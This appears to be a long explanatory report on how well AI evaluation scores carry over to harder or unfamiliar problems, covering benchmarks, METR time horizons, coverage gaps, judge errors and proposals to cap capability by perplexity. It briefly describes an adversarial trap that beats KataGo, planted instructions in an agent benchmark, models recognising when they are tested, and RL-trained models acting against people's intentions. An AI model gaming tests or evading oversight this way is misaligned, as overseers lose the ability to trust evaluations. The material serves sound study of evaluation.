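In the same year, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was proved with AI the same month. In December, according to Radar Digital, Google DeepMind announced that a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns the statistics of certain objects in number theory.

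These proofs are strong evidence that AI reasoning can carry over to harder problems. Nobody had solved these problems before, so no training data contained the solutions. The proofs are hard to reconcile with the view, drawn from the puzzle results, that language models can only repeat familiar solutions.

The proofs do not show that a model would reliably check 4,000 simple conditions. A search for a proof needs to succeed only once, and a computer can reject attempts that contain errors. ProLong, by contrast, gives a model one attempt at each problem, without tools, and counts every failure. If a system finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 will succeed, and a proof checker can identify it. Without a checker, the system would have about five valid proofs among the 500 and no reliable way to tell which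 they were.

Some of the difference may also be due to progress in models. The newest models in these graded tests date from April 2026, while DeepMind used an internal version of Gemini 4. A newer model might do much better on ProLong, but we could not infer how much better from the theorems it proves. People find a deep theorem far harder than a long list of simple deductions, but the same may not be true of a language model.

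## How well test scores carry over to other tests and to real use

Graded tests show where accuracy falls as one kind of problem gets larger, but people choosing between models usually want to know whether the model that scores best on one test will also do best on another test or at work. Researchers can study this by comparing the scores of many models, without inspecting the models or controlling their training. The best-known result of this kind suggests that the worry that high scores won't carry over is exaggerated.

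### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested them on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures and on pictures from a different source. For example, models trained to recognize animals in photos from some wildlife cameras also had to recognize them in photos from cameras in other places.

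Accuracy usually fell on the second test, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. On a graph of one score against the other, they lay close to a straight line. For seven tests based on two standard picture collections, the line accounted for 94% to 99.7% of the variation in the second score. The fit was looser for the wildlife photos, at 88% for models first trained on other pictures and 54% for models trained from scratch. On the collections where Miller and colleagues checked, changing a model's size, training data or training time moved it along the same line.

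If reasoning worked the same way, developers could mostly rely on the ordinary test score. Models would score lower on unfamiliar problems, but by a predictable amount, and raising their ordinary test score would also raise their score on unfamiliar problems.

However, the line is straight only on a stretched scale, where going from 95% to 99% is about as big a step as going from 50% to 75%. A score of 100% is infinitely far along this scale, so the line can't be used to rank models that all score 100% on the usual test. This was true of the ten addition models described earlier, which differed only on longer sums.

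Harder problems also break a condition that may produce the line. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an explanation by Mania and Sra that has two conditions. Each example must be about as likely to appear in one test as in the other, and a weaker model must rarely solve an example that a stronger one gets wrong. A sum with four nines in a row never appears among three-digit sums, so the first condition fails when the test goes beyond the trained range.

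Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions among image tests. One was Camelyon17, which tests whether models can detect breast cancer in images of tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this spread.

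### When the better score belongs to the worse model

A model with a higher test score can even perform worse on other data. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a collection of pictures appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on test pictures from that collection but 50% on pictures with random backgrounds. Another model uses only the bird and scores 90% on both. A developer who compares the models only on pictures from the collection will choose the first one.

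Teney and colleagues found this kind of trade-off in Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of ten image networks, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, those that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The differences on the familiar hospitals were small, so the trend was hard to see until they added models trained to rely on different features from one another. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other collections using standard training methods.

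Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the trade-off because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one graph, the downward trends disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical line, with nearly the same usual score but very different scores at the new hospital.

The table lists the patterns that such graphs can show. Teney and colleagues took the first four from an earlier study and added the last.

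| Scores on the two tests | Usual explanation |
|---|---|
| Rise together | The new test differs only mildly |
| Similar on the usual test, very different on the new one | Underspecification |
| Low for every model on the new test | The new test differs too much for anything to carry over |
| No clear pattern | Underspecification, among models that also differ on the usual test |
| One falls as the other rises | The usual test rewards a cue that misleads on the new one |

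The addition models fit the second row, and the parity models, which all failed on longer strings, fit the third. The experiment that capped the length of a model's solutions showed a mild form of the last pattern, because the best cap for familiar problems was not the best for a different task. The line found by Miller and colleagues is therefore good evidence about mild changes, but a tester can't assume that a change in difficulty is mild.

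### Language models on unfamiliar tests

Language models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data. This can make two unfamiliar tests look more closely related than they are. If scores on each test correlate at 0.95 with scores on familiar data, and the two tests have nothing else in common, their scores will correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

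*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each score that the usual score predicts, then correlates the remainders. In this example that correlation would be zero, so a model that did better than predicted on one unfamiliar test would be no more likely than other models with the same usual score to do well on the second. Success on one test outside the training distribution would then be weak evidence of success on the next.

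The size of the drop also depends heavily on what changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives a language model's accuracy, in percent, before and after small changes to several tasks.

| Task | Usual test | One alteration | Another alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging prices | 96 | 91 (currency format) | 80 (typos) |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 98 | 83 (another language) | 71 (rewording) |
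| Recalling facts | 90 | 86 (another language) | 78 (different worked examples) |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 65 | 60 (different option symbols) | 55 (an added distractor) |

None of these changes requires a longer chain of reasoning. In a fifth task, accuracy fell from 97% to 92% when the inputs were reworded but only to 96% when they were longer, so a tester who varied only length would have found almost nothing wrong.

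### School mathematics and an economics exam

Some researchers have rewritten whole tests while trying to keep the difficulty the same. Problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems from 2021, might have entered models' training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI therefore had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on GSM1k, which suggested that they had partly memorized the original problems. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

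Later that year, a team at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and varying the names and numbers. New numbers generally lowered scores, though not by much for the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more. One problem about picking kiwis included the detail that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. The models tested are now well out of date, but newer models still have trouble with irrelevant information.

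Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems that were not publicly available. Each problem came with and without a passage, typically 37 words long, that was irrelevant to the solution. Each model answered every version five times with a request to explain its answer and five times without.

The models answered 58.7% of questions correctly without the passage. Adding the passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly 7 to 18), and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The table shows the average accuracy of each kind of model, in percent.

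| Kind of model | Without the passage | With the passage | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons at length by default | 66.5 | 55.1 | 17 |
| Can reason at length but does not by default | 54.9 | 42.1 | 23 |
| Has no reasoning mode | 44.3 | 30.4 | 31 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the drops of 11.4, 12.8 and 13.9 points are not significantly different. As a percentage of their starting scores, the reasoning models lost least. "No protection" is too strong a conclusion, because the result doesn't rule out modest differences.

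The wrong answers looked much like right ones. When an explanation was requested, the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share whose conclusion followed from the written steps hardly changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Someone who checked only whether the steps led to the answer would miss most of these errors. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the damage from the passage.

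The passage lowered scores most on problems that the models had rated as easy. Scores fell by 17.6 points on the quarter rated easiest and by 6.1 points on the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because, for 42% of the pairs of model and problem in the hardest quarter, the model never found the answer even without the passage, so its score could not fall.

The experiment shows that a score can depend on features that don't affect the solution. It didn't include a neutral passage of the same length, so the extra text itself may have caused some of the drop in scores. It also didn't test people, and irrelevant information can mislead students too.

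### Go programs that lose to a simple trap

The board game Go is a more extreme example. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for years, but despite nearly perfect results they had a weakness that amateurs can exploit. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play well above human strength, even though human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

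The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all of it. People can learn this attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it without computer help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

These positions are unusual but not especially deep. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and two copies of it seldom build such rings, so it didn't learn to defend them, and ordinary games didn't reveal the weakness. Its rating still accurately measured its strength against opponents who played normally.

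In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues reported on three later defenses: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version, mostly with other forms of the same trap. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings but not to judge rings in general.

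This is strong evidence that a system can perform outstandingly on average and still have a consistent fault. It is weaker evidence about how often the fault matters, because the attackers could practise against a fixed opponent for as long as they liked. Few ordinary users do anything similar, although criminals who attack a deployed system might.

### Agents and the length of a task

Most tests of AI agents use work that people do, so testers can't set difficulty by counting disks or digits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. Skilled people attempt tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and for most tasks METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that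 relates the agent's success to human time.

The *50% time horizon*, H, is the human completion time at which the curve of predicted success crosses 50%. The predicted success rate on a task that takes a person t hours is 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵇ), where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and H is 12 hours, the agent should succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

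*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimates that time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can complete, have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up since 2024.

| Model | Added by METR or reported | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
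| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure, a doubling time of about 3.6 months, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. It is based on a newer set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, models have gone from completing two-hour tasks to completing week-long ones in about a year and a half. A model that could only repeat solutions of a fixed length would not show such progress.

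Time horizon estimates are much less certain than their trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the test set had few very long tasks and the best models were solving nearly all the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that reasonable errors in the human completion times could more than double or halve the horizons, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

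The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

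A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had had an even chance of success, it would have succeeded every time on only one task in 64 and failed every time on another one in 64. Most of its failures were therefore not bad luck, and how long these tasks take people did not show which ones it could do.

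### Work that is harder to check

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs, because each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and scored much lower when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's latest tests. These included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing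 tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of employees. This pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the models came, or how much time they would save someone who corrected their work.

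AI agents can fail at even short office tasks when one step depends on another. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios involving email, calendars, customer service and similar work. Most scenarios needed only one to three rounds of dependent actions, yet the best combination of model and software handled only 74.8% correctly. Accuracy fell as agents had more tools to choose from, and fell faster as tasks required more dependent steps. More than half of the stronger models' failures involved leaving out a required action, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Nearly a third of the scenarios also contained deliberate obstacles, such as error messages or planted instructions, so the overall score does not represent performance on ordinary office work.

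### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

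Success fell with length, but less than it would if agents failed at a constant rate per hour. If the longer tasks take twice as long, a constant failure rate would put success at 0.46², or 21%, in October and 0.23², or 5%, in March. Agents did much better than that in both months. As with GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the most likely reason is that agents can do some kinds of work and not others, whether the task is short or long.

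Success rates differed widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If the coding tasks were longer, that could explain part of the gap.

These rates are far below what METR's figures might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam takes this as evidence that the benchmark greatly overstates what models can do in practice.

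Different definitions explain some of the difference. METR times people who are new to a task, and a researcher who knows the project may need much less time for the same work. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a researcher, an hour in its estimates represents more work than an hour in METR's. OpenAI's rates also exclude any task in which a person intervened. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over an earlier six-month period involved at least one intervention. Researchers may have intervened because the agent was stuck, but also because they had forgotten to mention something or wanted a different result.

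Naam's ratios therefore don't measure how much ability fails to carry over. But definitions alone are unlikely to explain a factor of more than 30, since METR itself finds that agents do worse on messy work.

OpenAI's rising success rates are also hard to interpret because, as the company cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. If they learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those, the rates would rise even with the same model. If they assigned more ambitious tasks, the rates would understate the improvement.

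### Why a task failed

Agents at OpenAI failed to complete three quarters of the serving-code tasks without help. The work may have required more reasoning than they could manage, or it may have been no harder than other work but unlike anything in their training. The instructions may have left out something a colleague would have known, or an attempt may have failed by chance when a second would have succeeded. Any mixture of these causes could have produced the same success rate.

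Length doesn't separate the four difficulties either, because longer tasks tend to have more steps, fewer examples to train on, instructions that leave more unsaid, and another chance for a slip at each extra step. The ProLong test had the same problem on a smaller scale until its designers varied depth and length separately.

Some of these causes are easier to isolate than others. METR's repeated runs show how much is due to chance. Giving people the same instructions as the agents shows whether a task is possible from those instructions alone, though people may correctly guess what the instructions leave out. The economics exam held the solution fixed, so its 12-point drop can't be due to a longer calculation.

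Difficulty and unfamiliarity are the hardest to tell apart, since outsiders seldom know what a commercial model has seen in training. People's sense of difficulty is little help. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that leading models reach expert level on many demanding tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. When a model fails at a task that looks easy to us, the task may be hard for the model in a way we haven't recognized, or it may be new to the model.

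## Testing learned reasoning before deployment

Developers can often decide whether to release a model, and for what work, once they know which kinds of problems it fails on, even if they can't tell why it fails. An average score doesn't show which kinds those are, and it depends on the mix of problems in the test as well as on the model.

Suppose 95% of a test's problems are easy and 5% are hard, and a developer uses the test to choose between two models.

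| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy problems | 99% | 95% |
| Accuracy on hard problems | 20% | 70% |
| Average on the test | 95.05% | 93.75% |
| Average if half of real problems are hard | 59.5% | 82.5% |

Model A has the higher test score but would do much worse in use. Model B is better when hard problems make up more than about 7.4% of the real work, because its 50-point lead on those problems then outweighs its 4-point deficit on the rest.

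The same test could have shown this. In a test of 1,000 problems, 50 would be hard, and A would solve about 10 of those while B would solve about 35. Luck can't plausibly explain that difference, though it could easily explain the 1.3 points between their averages. Reporting separate scores for the hard problems and the rest would require no extra testing.

### A benchmark as a spread of difficulty

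In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem by placing every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark is then a set of equally weighted points on the scale, and a model's score is its average accuracy over them. The points may cluster where real problems are rare, which distorts comparisons between models. They may also leave part of the scale empty, which is called a *coverage gap*.

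Sun and colleagues place the questions on a difficulty scale using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. If every model answers every question equally often, this version ranks questions in the same order as their failure rates, but it spaces them differently, which affects the measured gaps in difficulty.

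Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch between a test and the desired mix of problems by the *Wasserstein distance*, W, which is the smallest average distance the test questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to produce the desired mix. If one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, its lead on the test differs from its lead on the desired mix by at most L × W. If its lead on the desired mix is larger than L × W, the test ranks the two models correctly.

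If the easy problems in the example above are at 0.25 on the scale and the hard ones at 0.75, B's lead rises from −4 points to +50 over half the scale, so L is 1.08. Turning the 95–5 mix into an even one moves 45% of the questions by 0.5, so W is 0.225. Their product is 0.243, or 24.3 points. B leads by 23 points on the even mix and trails by 1.3 on the test, a difference of 24.3 points, so the distortion is as large as the theorem allows.

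The bound is less useful when accuracy drops abruptly, as it does on many reasoning problems, because L is then very large. A tester also has to test across the range to know L, and can then calculate the averages directly.

When nobody knows what mix of problems to expect, Sun and colleagues recommend spreading the questions evenly. They prove that only an even spread is guaranteed to show a model's average lead in full, wherever on the scale the lead occurs. Whether a spread is even depends on the scale, since questions spaced evenly by estimated difficulty may not be evenly spaced by number of digits or proof steps.

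They then examined 25 benchmarks. They estimated difficulty for most of them by running 12 language models of widely varying ability up to 32 times on each question, and used published results for tests of agents. Ten benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The table shows six of the 25.

| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
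|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

Small tests have large gaps partly by chance. If 30 questions were placed at random along the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.13, so AIME24's 0.179 is not very surprising. With 164 questions, the average would be only about 0.03, and HumanEval's largest gap is roughly five times that.

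### What a coverage gap can hide

Suppose a model improves by at least some fixed amount over a stretch of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues prove that if the stretch is no wider than the test's largest gap in difficulty, no statistical method can be relied on to detect the improvement, however often the tester repeats the test. In the worst case, the whole improvement lies inside the gap, where there are no questions, so the results look the same as they would with no improvement. If the stretch is wider than the largest gap, it must include at least one question, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

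The theorem is about gains, but its argument applies equally to losses. Swapping the "before" and "after" curves turns an improvement into a loss of the same size over the same stretch of the scale, where the test still has no questions. A developer could retrain a model, see the same AIME24 score, and miss a total loss of ability over more than a sixth of the scale.

That worst case requires accuracy to fall inside the gap and recover beyond it. If accuracy never rises with difficulty, accuracy inside the gap must lie between the scores at its two ends, so scores of 95% and 90% at those ends would rule out a collapse. That assumption doesn't always hold. The Sudoku solver described earlier failed on puzzles with one empty cell, and some models trained on long logical proofs did far worse on short ones. Even when the assumption holds, it can't rule out a collapse beyond the hardest question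 tested, because the tester has no score at a higher difficulty.

A single scale also misses faults that have little to do with general difficulty, because it places each question by how often a range of models fail it. A model with the truncated carry might fail a sum that every other model gets right, and the questions added to fill gaps in the scale wouldn't necessarily include such a sum.

Sun and colleagues use a language model to fill gaps in difficulty between a test's existing questions. The model rewrites questions from near a gap, and other models' results show how hard each new version is. The best versions are rewritten further, and people review the final choice. On eight benchmarks, adding three questions reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The method aims for the middle of a gap, so it does not extend a test to problems harder than those it already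 contains.

### A test procedure

The failures found in small and large models suggest seven steps for testing a model before release.

1. Write down the procedure the model should follow and the axes along which its problems get harder. A single measure of size can miss the property that causes failure. For addition, the axes include the number of digits and the longest run of nines a carry must cross. For deduction, they include proof depth and the length of the text. Include unusually simple problems too.

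2. Plot accuracy along each axis, using equal numbers of problems at each level, and continue past the hardest level in training. This prevents easy problems from dominating the result. With 100 problems at a level, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, and 100 correct answers in a row put the failure rate at that level below about 3%. Outsiders who don't know the training range can start from the hardest problems that users are likely to bring.

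3. For each suspected shortcut, build problems on which it gives a wrong answer. Random problems rarely do this, as the sorting models showed with lists of consecutive numbers. Suspicions can come from errors in the previous step, from inspecting the model, or from a program that searches for failures, like the one that beat KataGo.

4. Compare several training runs on the hard problems, because copies with equal test scores may have learned different procedures. If 26% of runs learn the better procedure, as in the sorting study, five runs have about a 78% chance of including both versions. Few developers can afford to train a large model five times, but they can repeat the final stage of training or compare versions saved along the way. That only shows variation that arises after the part the copies share.

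5. Check the steps as well as the answers, especially when answers are easy to guess. On ProLong, GPT-5.5 often gave the right verdict without identifying the missing fact. Sound written steps are still no proof that the model used them.

6. Count admissions of failure separately from wrong answers. Suppose two models each solve 70 of 100 hard problems. One answers the other 30 wrongly, while the other gives five wrong answers and admits defeat on 25. Their accuracy is equal, but 30% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with under 7% of the second's. On yes-or-no problems, the model needs a way to report that it couldn't finish, or "no" may come to mean the same thing.

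7. Limit use to the tested range, and keep measuring the difficulty of the problems users bring. A change in the mix can lower accuracy without any change in the model. Model A above would fall from 95% to under 60% if hard problems rose from 5% to half of its work. Software can count the digits in a sum before the model starts, but nobody may know how deep a proof has to be until someone finds it. Limits on use are correspondingly harder to enforce for proofs.

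Passing these steps cannot prove that a model has the right procedure for problems of every size, because a wrong procedure could pass every test and still fail on slightly larger problems. But the steps can find many faults that a random test misses, and they show users which problems the evidence covers.

### Writing and grading the hard problems

Building a varied reasoning test takes a lot of work. For *GENERAL365*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) collected 365 original problems that require only school-level knowledge, such as working out people's ages and origins from a list of clues. For each problem, a language model proposed ten variants that changed the wording or the constraints but required the same core reasoning. Experts discarded faulty variants, wrote more where too few survived, and kept three for each original, 1,095 in total. The researchers also checked 1,460 grading decisions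 by hand and found 99.6% correct.

Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 26 models tested, at 62.8%. Models have improved since, but even at the time this was a poor estimate of how often a model would fail at everyday reasoning, because Liu and colleagues had removed problems that top models solved easily. Such a test is still useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models.

An agent's task may have no single right answer to check against, so developers often use a second language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that such a judge's most important error is the *false pass*, accepting failed work. For instance, the judge might accept a polished confirmation of a booking that never went through. Rejecting good work usually only means another attempt, while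 a false pass can lead developers to deploy a broken agent.

On simulated customer service tasks, a small model acting as judge passed 17.3% of failed attempts. Quinn and colleagues then automatically revised the judge's instructions using examples with known outcomes, and the figure fell to 11.5%. The difference is only three cases, so it is weak evidence for their method.

The original rate matters more to a tester, because false passes raise scores most where failures are most common. Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 90% on easy tasks to 20% on hard ones. A judge that passed 17.3% of failures and never rejected a success would report success rates of 92% and 34%, so the measured drop would be 58 points instead of 70. Developers should measure the judge's own errors at each level of difficulty, using tasks whose true outcomes they know.

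### Costs, and tests that wear out

Thorough testing is expensive. Testing three axes at ten levels each, with 100 problems per level, requires 3,000 problems. Five attempts at each problem, at 20,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, would use 300 million tokens. A computer can write and grade sums or Prolog programs for almost nothing, but timing a person on a long programming task can take a week. If money is short, testers should probably spend it on the levels and shortcuts most likely to cause harm, and spend less on narrowing the error bars for easy problems.

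A test also stops being useful as models approach its maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when the test appeared, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Near that score, differences between models depend increasingly on the faulty questions.

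Hard problems can lose their value as tests much sooner if a developer uses them to guide training, as with the runs of nines described earlier. The developer therefore needs a separate set of hard cases that test other features, preferably kept by people who don't train the model. Even these cases stop being a reliable test if the developer looks at the result, retrains, and tries again until the model passes.

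### When nobody can check the hard answers

Developers often want to use models on problems that people can't solve, and the testing procedure has no answer key for these. Some still have answers that are easy to check, such as formal proofs, which a computer can verify. In other cases, a tester can construct the problem from its answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking the model for the factors.

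If neither approach works, a tester can look for contradictions between answers. A model with the truncated carry gets 0 for 9,999 + 1. It also gets 0 for 1 + 9,999, so swapping the numbers doesn't reveal the error. But if we ask it to add 1 to 4,999 and then add 5,000, it correctly gets 5,000 and then 10,000. The two totals should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the same fault may affect both.

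Another option is to test models on problems nobody has solved. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests that tests with known solutions may no longer be enough, and points to collections of open research problems, such as a section of the FrontierMath benchmark. A verified solution to one of these is excellent evidence of ability, but we learn very little from a failure, since the problem may be beyond everyone or have no solution.

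The remaining option is to extrapolate from hard problems that people can check. The training experiments showed that ability often carries over to problems a few times longer. That supports extending the tested range cautiously, with people or other systems checking what they can, but it doesn't justify relying on a model's unverified answers to much harder problems.

### Testing for too much ability

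In much official testing before release, testers want evidence that a model can't help someone cause serious harm, whereas the testers discussed so far wanted evidence that a model can do something. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes how developers specify dangerous abilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about release. In one method, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. This is closer to real use than a list of questions because it measures what people can do with the model.

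The risk in this kind of testing is that a model could gain a dangerous skill at a level where the test has no tasks, and its score would stay low. The coverage gap theorem applies here in its original form.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by pointing to upper limits on the risk. A test that a model fails can support such a limit, but once the model passes every available test, the tests no longer show where its ability ends. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, said in a call for proposals that capability evaluations are not on track for the role people expect them to play. It added that commitments to act when a model reaches some threshold depend on accurate evaluations.

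In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist expects further major abilities to appear as pretraining improves (Pachocki, 2026). He doesn't know what they will be, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to become less effective, and models to get better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

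### The dispute over perplexity

As a remedy, Pachocki proposes tracking a measure that doesn't depend on guessing which abilities will appear. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, and its *perplexity* is e raised to that average. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

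He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

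Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of a model's reasoning ability. Kaplan compares losses with Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses despite the 22-point difference in their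 scores.

Kaplan also thinks developers could avoid the limit with almost no downside by making the number worse without weakening the model. For example, they might save some of the training text until after the measurement. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

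Another criticism is that loss per token depends on how a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second would cross a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct this particular distortion.

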